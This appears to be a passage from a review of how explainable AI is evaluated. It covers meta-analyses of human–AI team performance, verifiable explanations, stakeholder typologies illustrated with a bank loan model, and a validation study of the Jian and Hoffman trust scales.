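g = (mean of the person with AI − mean of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for small samples

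By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the beer study, people given advice with confidence scored seven points higher than people working alone, an effect size of about 0.96. The effect size is large mainly because most people's scores were close together.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 such effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well the person alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. In 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Almost none of the studies it covers were in the first meta-analysis.

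| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Against the person alone | g = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), 370 effects | g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), 1,955 effects |
| Against the better partner | g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), 370 effects | g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), 171 effects |
| Explanations | No significant difference: −0.25 with, −0.21 without, against the better partner | Larger gains over the person alone |

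Both meta-analyses found that people do better with AI than alone, but that the combination usually does worse than the better partner alone. The second estimate isn't clearly worse than the first, since the ranges in brackets overlap. It comes from just 54 experiments, because fewer than one in ten of the 1,955 effects had an AI-alone score. Dropping eight outlying experiments moved it to −0.20. In the newer meta-analysis, AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each step, so errors may remain. Both meta-analyses may also overstate the gain over the person alone, because smaller experiments reported larger gains.

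The two meta-analyses may be compatible on explanations, though they seem to disagree. In *AutoAnalysis*, explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone. If explanations merely made people accept more advice, they would produce this result whenever the AI was better at the task than the person. The association is also exploratory, because the researchers tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests. Studies with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways.

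A reanalysis of the 2024 data suggests that the average may hide a benefit from giving people feedback as well as explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that the typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether each answer was right. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions with such feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people had both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.3), although the range (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

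They think feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable, which makes its explanations useful. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the pattern could come from other differences between them. Only 24 effects had both feedback and explanations. It is also unclear why Berger and colleagues count 172 effects with explanations when Vaccaro and colleagues count 142 in the same data. A positive result with both feedback and explanations doesn't show that the explanations caused it, since Bansal's participants had feedback and did as well without explanations. A loan officer would have to wait years for such feedback, because borrowers take that long to repay or default.

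### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They think most explanations add little because they describe how the AI reached its answer instead. Whether that description is faithful to the model matters little for a single decision. Vasconcelos and colleagues reached a similar view with their mazes, where a highlighted path let people check the AI's exit without solving the maze.

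The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose a person needs s minutes to solve a case alone and c minutes to check the AI's answer, and the AI is right with probability p. If she checks first and solves the case herself only when the answer fails, she needs c + (1 − p)s minutes on average. This is less than s only if

c < p × s

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, checking its answers saves time only if checking takes less than 80% as long as solving. If a person can check perfectly, and is as accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the rest, her accuracy becomes p + (1 − p)h, where p is the AI's accuracy and h is hers alone. For the mazes, where the AI was right 80% of the time and people alone 83.5%, this gives 96.7%. Even a poor AI can help. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is 80% accurate at sorting images into 1,000 classes. With an AI that is right only 10% of the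 time but whose answers she can verify, she would reach 82%.

Simple factual questions are like the mazes. If the AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trustworthy encyclopedia, the reader doesn't need to check further. In Fok and Weld's film review example, by contrast, the AI wrongly calls a review positive and highlights early praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader has to read to the end to find this out, so checking the AI's answer takes about as long as judging the review without it. This fits the results for beer reviews.

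Small changes to a task can also make an explanation useless. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest path, one highlighted path is no longer enough to answer it. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. All five results with verifiable explanations showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 didn't show it, and in the remaining three, people did as well with only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were public, and nobody had randomly assigned participants across these studies to verifiable or unverifiable explanations.

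The claim that explanations help only through verification is probably too strong. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive text, a task where highlighted words don't let people verify an answer, and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. This needn't contradict Fok and Weld if the AI alone would have done even better, because their goal is complementary performance. They also describe another way to reach that goal, learning where the system fails. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow without first calculating the right exposure. Explanations of where a model tends to be right, which Guo and colleagues recommend, could help a loan officer in the same way.

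### Time, fairness and skill

Accuracy leaves out much of what a bank might want from an explanation. If officers are equally accurate but need half the time, they can handle twice as many applications. Bansal and colleagues didn't test whether explanations made decisions faster, but among participants who mentioned using explanations, 27% for the beer reviews and 32% for the book reviews said they used the highlighted words to skim. Researchers could time the decisions instead of relying on such remarks. They should report time next to accuracy, since people can trade one for the other. *AutoAnalysis* also warns that gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality are not equivalent even after conversion to the same scale.

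Average accuracy can also rise while some applicants fare worse. A loan officer and a model might together make fewer mistakes overall but refuse loans to more self-employed people who would have repaid. To assess fairness, a researcher has to count each kind of mistake separately for each group.

Studies can also measure what people can do without the AI. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, observe that people's own skill often fails to improve, or even declines, when they rely on AI advice. They blame this partly on "unilateral" explanations, which justify the AI's choice without considering what the person was thinking. Their alternative is to predict what a person would probably choose and explain how the AI's choice differs. For instance, if most officers would refuse an applicant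 because of a recent job change, the explanation could show why the model gives that change little weight.

In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved independent decision-making significantly more than unilateral ones, without reducing accuracy while people had the AI. Measuring only joint performance would have given little reason to prefer one over the other. The experiment compared two kinds of explanation, so by itself it doesn't show that people learn more with AI advice than by practising alone.

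### Objections to performance as the measure

The result depends heavily on how good the AI is compared with the person. In the 2024 meta-analysis, combinations did better than the better partner alone when people were stronger (g = 0.46) and worse when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. This difference is much larger than any effect of the explanations. A researcher can therefore make the same explanation look good or bad by choosing a different model or different cases, and a result may not hold once a better model replaces the old one.

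Matching the AI's accuracy to people's, as Bansal and colleagues did, only partly solves this. If both get 84% right but fail on the same cases, neither can correct the other. This is roughly what happened with the book reviews, where advice shown with the AI's confidence improved people's accuracy by 2.2%, compared with 20.1% for the law questions. Researchers should also report how much people's mistakes overlap with the AI's.

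Another objection is that a performance score doesn't show why an explanation worked or failed. An explanation that didn't help may have contained nothing useful, or people may have ignored it. To tell which, *Explanations are a Means to an End* compares the best score anyone could reach using people's own answers with the best score using those answers and the explanation. In its reanalysis of an experiment on judging the sentiment of texts, the two were very close. The explanations held little information that people lacked, so it isn't surprising that they didn't help. Researchers could first run a pilot without explanations to find out what people get wrong, then choose the explanation that adds the most.

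Performance studies also need many participants and tasks with known answers. Bansal and colleagues picked unambiguous reviews to keep the answers clear, so their results provide little evidence about cases on which reasonable people disagree. A study needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and nearly 10,000 in each to detect one of 0.04, the gap between results with and without explanations in the 2024 meta-analysis. With about 100 people per condition, a study can easily miss small but real benefits.

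### When the AI is far better than the person

Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. To do better than the AI alone, the person would have to find its one mistake in 100,000 cases and correct it, without wrongly overruling the AI anywhere else. An explanation may be good even if it doesn't lead to this, so it is unreasonable to demand complementary performance here.

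Outperforming the person working alone, on the other hand, is too easy a test for the pair, because anyone who copies the AI will pass it. Raees and Papangelis point out that such people are merely complying with the system.

A fair standard depends on what would happen without the officer. If the bank could lawfully let the model decide, and officers make its decisions worse, the bank needs some other reason to involve them. If the law requires an officer, the useful comparison is between officers who see the advice with an explanation and those who see it without one. Where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues accept the weaker condition that the team outperforms the human alone (T > H). Fok and Weld say the aim in such cases may be to match the AI, and that explanations can help because they tend to make people trust its advice. But they also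 call it naive to think that people provide meaningful oversight when explanations have led them to trust the AI blindly.

The officer may also be worth having if she prevents the worst mistakes. Suppose the model alone makes five mistakes in 1,000 loans, three minor and two severe, while the officer and model together make twelve, all minor. The model alone is more accurate, but if a severe mistake costs ten times as much as a minor one, its mistakes cost as much as 23 minor ones, compared with 12 when the officer and model work together.

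## The case for starting from the user: stakeholder types and the questions they ask

A bank may be content if a loan officer and a model together make only a few minor mistakes. But one of those mistakes may be refusing a loan to a woman who would have repaid it. She can't learn from the bank's error count why it refused her, whether she can challenge the decision, or what to do before she applies again. Some researchers therefore argue that evaluators must know who needs an explanation, and what for, before they choose whether to measure satisfaction, understanding, reliance or performance.

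Liao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) that some researchers ask participants which explanation is "better" without giving them a goal by which to judge. Their paper starts from the same premise as *Measures for explainable AI*, that the worth of an explanation depends on the person who receives it. Researchers therefore need to find out what that person already understands, and what they need to understand for their purpose, before picking a measure. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), Preece, Harborne and colleagues attribute the confusion over the word "explainable" to its use by several communities with different concerns.

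Neglecting the user also has practical effects. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) cites interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, who found that many organisations say they want to explain their systems to users, but only their own developers use the explanation methods.

### Four ways to sort people

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) sort people by their role in relation to a system. In one of their examples, a loan application, creators build the model, operators enter the application and receive the output, and executors make the decision about the applicant, who is the decision-subject. Data-subjects are people whose records trained the model, and examiners audit it. The employee who meets the customer in this example is only an operator, because senior staff have already decided how the bank acts on a score. An officer who can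 overrule the model is an executor as well as an operator.

Sorting stakeholders by role reveals conflicts of interest. An applicant wants to know how to lower her risk score, and the lender worries that she will game the system if she finds out. Roles also determine which information is useful. A past customer whose record the lender used to train the model never sees its outputs, so explanations of single outputs don't help her. She needs to know what data the lender used and how.

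*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, by Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, reviews 226 papers and divides users by expertise into AI novices, data experts and AI experts. It assigns eight design goals to these groups (novices get four, including privacy awareness and bias reduction) and matches the goals with kinds of measure, such as tests of mental models or task performance. Researchers can use this almost as a lookup table. But the data experts include both experts in a subject and experts in data analysis, so a loan officer who has never written code counts as one. Mohseni and colleagues say that they separated the groups mainly for convenience and that the goals overlap.

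Suresh and colleagues object to sorting people by role or by level of expertise. A role such as "consumer" covers both doctors and patients, who need different explanations, and a scale from novice to expert leaves out what people know from experience. They instead describe people by three kinds of knowledge: formal knowledge from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from lived experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the surrounding society. For example, a loan applicant from a neighbourhood where banks long refused to lend has personal knowledge of the surrounding society, which may affect what explanation she accepts if a bank refuses her.

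They treat people's needs separately. Under two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, they list seven objectives:

- debugging or improving the model,
- checking that it complies with rules,
- deciding how to act on its output,
- justifying such an action to others,
- finding out how one's own data is used,
- learning about the subject,
- contesting a decision.

Any stakeholder can have any of these goals. Officers can help developers with debugging, for example, because an officer who knows that fishermen earn most of their income in summer may be the first to notice that the model disadvantages them.

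Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, start from what people want from explainable AI. They searched more than 100 publications and listed 29 such wishes, including fairness, accountability, usability and the chance to gain scientific insight. Existing measures concentrate on only two of them, calibrated trust and better joint performance. They assign the wishes to users, developers, affected parties, regulators and deployers, who decide to bring a system into use.

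Their most useful idea for measurement is that a wish can be satisfied in two ways. A wish for fairness is substantially satisfied if the model is fair, and epistemically satisfied if the person can tell whether it is. An explanation can help people judge whether a model is fair, but it often does nothing to make the model fairer. If a bank introduces explanations, a researcher who asks only whether lending became fairer may find little improvement, even though regulators can now see what is wrong.

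The same two people look quite different under the four schemes:

| Scheme | Sorts by | Loan officer | Refused applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomsett and colleagues | Role | Operator, and executor if she can overrule the model | Decision-subject |
| Mohseni and colleagues | Expertise | Data expert | AI novice |
| Suresh and colleagues | Knowledge and objectives | Knows lending from practice; wants to act on the output and justify it | Knows her own circumstances; may want to contest the decision |
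| Langer and colleagues | Wishes | User who wants a usable system and calibrated trust | Affected party who wants fairness |

The last two schemes are more helpful for choosing a measure because they include what the person is trying to achieve. A researcher who knows only that someone is a decision-subject still has to ask what that person wants.

### Designing from the questions

One way to learn what users need from an explanation is to collect people's questions and treat each explanation as an answer. Liao, Gruen and Miller took this approach in *Questioning the AI* (2020). According to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), they interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM to find the gaps between explanation algorithms and what products need. In 2021, Liao and other colleagues turned the approach into a four-step design procedure.

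The first step is to collect the questions. The bank's researcher might sit with officers as they work through old files and write down everything the officers would like to ask the model. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) describes a related proposal, that data scientists who find it hard to discuss explanation methods with other people ask those people what they want to achieve. An officer can say that she has to justify a refusal to a customer by Friday, even though she can't say whether she prefers SHAP to LIME.

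Next, the researcher sorts the questions into types, such as how, why, why not, what if and performance, and chooses an explanation that could answer each type. Mohseni and colleagues describe six types and the explanations that go with them, but do not include performance. The table below adds performance, and its last column lists a possible way to carry out the fourth step, evaluating each explanation against the question that prompted it.

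| Type | Example from the bank | Explanation | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How | How does the model judge applicants in general? | A simplified picture of the whole model, such as a few rules | She predicts outputs for new applicants |
| Why | Why did it mark him as risky? | The features or rules behind this output | She names the main factors |
| Why not | Why isn't he low-risk, like the last applicant? | The reasons for the difference from what she expected | She picks the difference that mattered |
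| What if | What if he had one credit inquiry instead of six? | A form in which she can change the record | She predicts outputs for changed records |
| How to | What would get him approved? | A counterfactual | She proposes a change, and the researcher runs it through the model |
| What else | Which past applicants were like him? | Similar cases with similar outputs | She picks a new case that the model would treat the same way |
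| Performance | How often is it wrong about people like him? | Error rates for different groups | She says for which applicants she would doubt it |

Sorting the questions can prevent a mismatch that a satisfaction score would hardly reveal. Developers often use feature importance for both "why" and "why not" questions. A bar chart with six recent inquiries at the top may answer the officer's "why". But if the previous applicant also had six inquiries and the model rated him as low-risk, the inquiries can't explain why the two men were rated differently, so the chart doesn't answer her "why not".

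Like the curiosity checklist, the method is limited because people ask only about what they notice. The 20 people in the 2020 interviews were designers, whose idea of what users ask may also be incomplete. A careful researcher would add her own questions to the list, especially about cases where the model fails.

*Measures for explainable AI* lists ten questions that lead people to seek an explanation. Four are versions of how, why, why not and what if. Others concern working with the tool: how to use it, how much effort it will take, how to avoid its failure modes, and what to do when it gets something wrong. An explanation of one output rarely answers these practical questions, and users probably need training or a list of known errors instead.

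None of the ten questions is about what would have to change to get a different result. That is the applicant's main question, but the list is for people who use a system, and the applicant doesn't, so the omission makes sense. Hoffman and colleagues also describe several of the goals behind the questions as feelings, such as a feeling of trust because the system is predictable. A researcher who took these descriptions literally would measure success with a questionnaire instead of the tests in the table.

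### Matching criteria to contexts

Most developers can't run a user study for every question, so Liao and colleagues set out to guide them by finding which properties of an explanation matter most for which purpose, an approach they call contextualized evaluation. They took twelve criteria for a good explanation from earlier papers. Some describe how the explanation relates to the model, such as faithfulness (another name for fidelity), completeness and stability (it stays consistent for similar cases). Others depend on the person, such as comprehensibility, interactivity (it can answer follow-up questions) and personalization. Two concern limits, namely whether the explanation conveys the AI's uncertainty and whether it makes its own limitations clear ("translucence").

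They also listed six contexts of use: improving a model, assessing what it can do, making decisions with its help, adjusting it to suit one's own needs, learning about a subject, and auditing.

Two groups then rated how important each criterion is in each context, on a five-point scale. The first group was 35 experts in explainable AI, mostly researchers. Each rated the criteria for one of five applications, which included evaluating loans and advising on personal investments. The second group was 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets and rated only the investment application. They first learned the twelve terms through exercises about a film recommender, and had to get at least half right. They skipped the context of improving a model, since few had built one.

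With the two groups combined, faithfulness scored far above the other criteria for auditing (4.66) but was level with several of them for decision support (4.22). Completeness scored 4.28 for auditing and 3.34 for decision support. An auditor needs an account of the whole model, but an officer handling one file doesn't. For assessing what a system can do, people rated comprehensibility and openness about limits slightly above faithfulness. Uncertainty and translucence scored above 3.9 in every context, although developers have few methods that provide them.

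The experts and the crowd workers agreed on a good deal but differed on how much users should have to do to get an explanation from the AI. The experts rated interactivity highest of the twelve criteria for decision support (4.29), while the crowd workers ranked it seventh (3.81). The crowd workers rated personalization higher than the experts did (3.88 versus 3.14). Liao and colleagues suspect that users would rather have the system offer the right explanation than have to ask for it. If so, a developer who relies on the experts' ratings might build a chatbot when users would prefer a better explanation on the first screen.

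These are opinions about imagined situations, and the crowd workers were rating explanations for audits they would probably never carry out. The thirty-five experts were split over five applications, about seven for each, so the lack of a significant difference between applications is weak evidence that loans and medicine are alike.

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights. A developer scores an explanation method on each criterion and calculates a weighted total for each context. Take just two criteria, and suppose that method A, which shows similar past cases, scores 0.9 for comprehensibility and 0.2 for completeness. Method B lists all the model's rules and scores the other way round. For decision support the weights are 4.07 and 3.34:

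A = (4.07 × 0.9 + 3.34 × 0.2) / (4.07 + 3.34) = 0.58

B = (4.07 × 0.2 + 3.34 × 0.9) / (4.07 + 3.34) = 0.52

For auditing, with weights of 3.60 and 4.28, the order reverses, and A scores 0.52 and B 0.58. That order makes sense, but the scores of two very different methods are only 0.06 apart because people rated nearly every criterion as fairly important. A small error in either the scores or the ratings could reverse the order. The ratings are therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for choosing the better method.

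Liao and colleagues also use them to criticise the popular test of having people predict a model's output. If officers mainly need to know when the model is unsure, this test doesn't measure whether an explanation helps them. The researchers propose asking people to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain, then checking whether they are right.

### One model, five people

Applied to the loan model, the argument leads to five different studies. The measures below are suggestions that follow from the typologies.

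| Person | Question | Measure | What success looks like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | Is the refusal sound, and what could I change? | Challenges to faulty and to sound refusals; changes she proposes | She challenges the faulty ones and knows a change that would work |
| Officer | Should I follow the model on this file? | RAIR, RSR and the cost of her final decisions | She makes fewer costly mistakes than with the advice alone |
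| Developer | Why does the model go wrong, and how do I repair it? | Planted faults that she finds and repairs | The repaired model does better on new loans |
| Auditor | Does the model treat any group unfairly? | Verdicts on several models, some with planted bias | She condemns the biased models and clears the others |
| Regulator | Did the lender follow the rules, and who is accountable for a mistake? | Reconstructions of old decisions with known causes | Two examiners independently find the right cause |

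Explanations for applicants should be tested on whether they help people challenge the right refusals, which most studies of reliance don't measure. Suppose 100 volunteers each imagine receiving a refusal letter from a bank, and half the letters contain an error, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else. Without an explanation, 20 of the 50 people with faulty letters and 10 of the 50 with sound ones decide to challenge the bank. A good explanation might change these figures to 35 and 10. One that raises them to 45 and 40 only makes people complain more. One that lowers them to 5 and 5 persuades people to accept refusals they should challenge, though it might get the best satisfaction ratings of the three.

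European law gives applicants some claim to such explanations. Suresh and colleagues cite the right to contest an automated decision in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and Langer and colleagues say the regulation arguably requires explanations too. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages, is more explicit. It applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output affects someone significantly and, in their view, adversely. The Act lists judging creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The organisation using the system must clearly explain the part the AI played and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to say what the applicant should change. A bank could therefore comply without answering the applicant's most practical question, so a study should test whether an explanation meets the legal requirement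 and whether it tells the applicant what to change.

The officer's second question is how to justify the decision to the customer. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed people who build and use models in industry. One of them, the head of AI at a bank that evaluates credit automatically, needed explanations for this purpose. An explanation may help the officer decide well even if she can't pass it on to the customer. To test whether she can, researchers could have her explain a refusal to a volunteer and then check what the volunteer thinks the reasons were.

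Developers can misunderstand explanations even though they know how models work. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) found that data scientists misread the output of interpretability tools and trusted the tools too much. To see how this could happen, suppose someone plants a fault in credit data by entering 0 for "months since the last credit inquiry" when an applicant has never had one. The model then treats people with no inquiries as if they had made one this month. A feature-importance chart puts this item at the top, which a developer could take as confirmation that recent inquiries are a warning sign. She would probably rate the chart as useful, but asking her to find the fault would show whether she had understood the chart.

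An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't reflect the model is dangerous for auditors because it could lead them to approve a biased model, which fits the high rating for faithfulness in auditing. Tomsett and colleagues add that auditors, unlike other groups, need past explanations. An investigator looking at a refusal from last year needs the explanation the system would have given then, so the bank has to store its explanations or be able to reproduce them exactly. That is harder if the model keeps learning from new data. A study that shows auditors only fresh outputs would miss this problem.

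Langer and colleagues describe regulators as watchdogs over the whole interaction between a system and everyone around it, with accountability as one of their main concerns. A wrong refusal could come from the data, the model, the officer or the bank's policy, and an explanation of the model alone may not show which. Regulators may also want a standard scale for comparing lenders. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* describes one, IEEE P7001, which defines levels of transparency for five stakeholder groups. For end users, level 3 means the system can answer "why" questions about specific cases, and level 4 means it can also answer "what if" questions. Because these levels describe what a system offers, a lender could reach level 4 with answers that no applicant understands. A regulator who cares about applicants would also need the results of user tests.

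### How well the approach holds up

The evidence behind the typologies is thin. Tomsett and colleagues call theirs a "first draft". Suresh and colleagues checked theirs by using it to classify 58 papers, and found that every category turned up more than once. The vocabulary therefore fits what researchers write about users, but users may want something else. Researchers also neglect some needs, since 21 papers discussed debugging and 21 discussed justifying actions, but only seven discussed contesting a decision and six discussed how people's data is used. Langer and colleagues point out that most of the publications behind their list of 29 wishes merely claim that explanations satisfy those wishes. Where a paper didn't say who held a wish, Langer and colleagues assigned it themselves, mostly by common sense.

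To test whether the best explanation depends on the group, researchers could give applicants and officers the same two explanations, counterfactuals and similar cases, and measure how well each one answers each group's own question. If counterfactuals work best for applicants and similar cases work best for officers, the distinction between the groups is worth making. If the same explanation works best for both, the bank doesn't need separate ones.

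People can also hold several roles at once and move between them. The officer may have a mortgage with her own bank, which makes her a data-subject if the bank trains the model on it, and an applicant the next time she wants to borrow. Her needs also change as she gets used to the model, a point Suresh and colleagues make in criticizing fixed roles. Hong and colleagues found that people in different roles negotiate what an explanation should do as a project moves from planning to use. These changes are a much stronger objection to choosing a measure by job title than to choosing one by question, since a person with two roles can ask two questions and a researcher can test both.

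Some requests for explanations also shouldn't be granted in full. Langer and colleagues give the example of someone who asks why he scored badly on a personnel selection test, where the answer might let later candidates cheat. A lender can raise the same worry about applicants, though it can also use that worry as an excuse not to explain its decisions. An applicant who pays off a debt to lower her risk score isn't cheating if it makes her more likely to repay. The worry is stronger for features she can change without becoming more likely to repay. Researchers can examine this by checking whether people who follow an explanation's advice become safer borrowers or only get better scores.

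Tailoring measures to each type of user makes results harder to combine. Vaccaro and colleagues could pool experiments because all of them measured how well people did a task with and without AI. If one team counts the faults that developers find and another counts the refusals that applicants challenge, their results can't show which explanation method is better overall. Advocates of starting from the user can reply that the overall question has no answer. But the freedom to choose a measure also makes it easy to present a failure as a success. A team whose explanations don't help officers can report that developers found them useful. Teams would prevent this by naming the person, the question and the measure before collecting data.

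To keep some results comparable, Suresh and colleagues suggest testing similar explanation methods on small tasks that several objectives share, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable or spotting discriminatory behaviour. An officer deciding whether to lend and a lawyer contesting the refusal both have to judge how reliable the prediction was, so both could take the same test. For complete systems, where two people may work towards the same objective in quite different ways, Suresh and colleagues recommend observing and talking to users, although most of the comparability is then lost.

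## Do the questionnaires measure what they claim to?

Results would be comparable again if every team used the same questionnaire and a given score meant the same thing in every study. Researchers who build questionnaires think this is achievable. They argue that the present ones are weak because most come from research on older machines and hardly anyone has tested them on AI, and that careful construction and testing would solve the problem. Sceptics argue that no questionnaire can measure ideas such as trust and transparency until researchers agree on what they are. Hoffman describes trust as a changing mixture of justified and unjustified attitudes, which supports the sceptics.

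Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues want better questionnaires. Their paper *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) also names several concepts that researchers often fail to separate from trust, including calibrated trust, situational trust and perceived trustworthiness. *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, 2026) describes similar confusion over transparency, which some researchers treat as a synonym for explainability and others as a separate concept.

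### Testing the trust scales on a car and a chatbot

Scharowski and colleagues tested Hoffman's trust scale and Jian's Trust between People and Automation scale on 1,485 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant watched two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system behaved well and the other badly. The good car drove through a city without trouble, while the bad one approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. Participants filled in both questionnaires after each video.

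The main test was a confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor, and the analysis shows how well that structure reproduces the correlations in the answers. A common index of the misfit is the RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation):

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

Here χ² measures the gap between the data and the model, df is the number of ways the data could have contradicted the model, and N is the number of completed questionnaires. An RMSEA of zero is a perfect fit. The CFI (comparative fit index) compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated, and a CFI of 1 is a perfect fit. Scharowski and colleagues wanted an RMSEA below .06 and a CFI of at least .95.

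Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. That model fitted badly, with an RMSEA of .157 and a CFI of .887. Scharowski and colleagues then ran an exploratory factor analysis, which looks for a structure instead of testing one. The items formed two groups, one for trust and one for distrust. Two items fitted poorly. The item about being wary of the AI was related about equally to both groups, and the item about being familiar with the AI was only weakly related to either. Without these two items, a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, with an RMSEA of .110 and a CFI of .961.

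The version Scharowski and colleagues published in 2025 gives .103 and .952 for two factors. With either set of figures, two factors fit much better than one, but the RMSEA is still far above the study's own limit of .06. In the preprint, the researchers also used the same answers to find and test the two-factor model, which favours the model.

Internal consistency was high. Cronbach's alpha was .96 for trust and .86 for distrust in the preprint, and .94 and .88 in the later version.

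### Are trust and distrust two things?

Across all the videos, trust and distrust scores correlated at −.67 in the preprint and about −.70 in the later version. Much of this correlation arises because the bad systems made nearly everyone both less trusting and more distrustful, so it is weaker evidence that trust and distrust are opposites than it looks. A rough correction using the published means and standard deviations puts the correlation among people who watched the same video at only about −.4. Many people who trusted a system less than others did were therefore not correspondingly more distrustful of it.

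Other findings support this. A 2008 study by Spain and colleagues, which Scharowski and colleagues cite, found two factors when people rated ordinary automation. In the 2024 data, distrust correlated more strongly with negative feelings (.46) than with positive ones (−.14), while trust correlated about as strongly with positive feelings (.40) as with negative ones (−.32).

The separation of trust and distrust into two factors could also come from how the items are worded. All the trust items are favourable statements about the AI and all the distrust items are unfavourable. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and others answer unfavourable statements more cautiously. Either habit can produce two factors even if the questionnaire measures only one attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't settle whether trust has one dimension or two. Researchers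 could test whether wording is the cause by writing favourable and unfavourable statements for both trust and distrust. For instance, "I see no reason to suspect the AI" is a favourable statement about distrust. If the items still grouped into trust and distrust, wording would not be the cause.

Until then, anyone who reverses the distrust items and averages all twelve risks a false result. People who watched the bad chatbot averaged 1.8 for trust and 4.6 for distrust on scales from 1 to 7. If its developers added an explanation that lowered the distrust ratings by one point, five of the twelve items would improve by a point and the combined score would rise by 5/12, or about 0.4. The developers would report that their explanation increased trust, even if the trust ratings had not changed.

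Readers can't separate the two effects in older studies that published only the combined score. For new studies, Scharowski and colleagues advise leaving out the items on wariness and familiarity and checking the factor structure before interpreting the scores. They advise teams with too few participants for that check to share their results so that others can pool the data.

### How Hoffman's trust scale did

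Scharowski and colleagues found that a single factor fitted Hoffman's trust scale well, with a CFI of .986. The RMSEA was .073, which is above their limit of .06, but they accepted it because another guideline allows values up to .08. Alpha was .95. They also tested each video separately, using two factors and ten items for Jian's scale:

| Video | Jian: RMSEA | Jian: CFI | Hoffman: RMSEA | Hoffman: CFI |
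| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good car | .120 | .934 | .059 | .986 |
| Bad car | .109 | .940 | .050 | .990 |
| Good chatbot | .110 | .943 | .089 | .959 |
| Bad chatbot | .064 | .982 | .047 | .992 |

Hoffman's scale held its structure in nearly every case, while Jian's came close to the limits only for the bad chatbot. An earlier study by Perrig, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2023) found less support for Hoffman's scale. According to Scharowski and colleagues, its participants used a property valuation system that never misbehaved. Jian's scale again split into two factors, and Hoffman's fitted well only after an item was removed. The difference may come from the task or from the lack of a bad system, but one more study isn't enough to tell which.

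Both scales separated the good systems from the bad. On Hoffman's scale, which runs from 1 to 5, the good chatbot averaged 3.55 and the bad one 1.73, and the good and bad cars averaged 3.14 and 1.65. Scharowski and colleagues count this as criterion validity, and it shows that the scores respond to how a system behaves. But the test was easy, because the bad chatbot gave absurd answers, such as that the sky is brown. Researchers who study explanations usually compare two displays of the same model, such as two bar charts, and the scales may not detect differences that small.

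Participants also had nothing to lose, because they only watched videos and never had to rely on the system. Trust in Lee and See's sense requires the person to be vulnerable. On average, viewers rated the scene with the bad car 89 out of 100 for risk, but the risk was to the pedestrian. Their trust ratings may have been closer to judgments of the system's trustworthiness than to trust. Scharowski and colleagues raise a similar doubt about Jian's scale, which could be measuring something related to trust rather than trust itself.

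The researchers also measured situational trust, which is supposed to be related to general trust but distinct from it. The results support the sceptics, because the scores hardly distinguish the two. Situational trust correlated at .86 with the trust half of Jian's scale and at .88 with Hoffman's, almost as high as the .93 correlation between those two general trust scales. One reason may be that people who have just watched a short video can base their answers only on that situation.

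### What testing the other questionnaires have had

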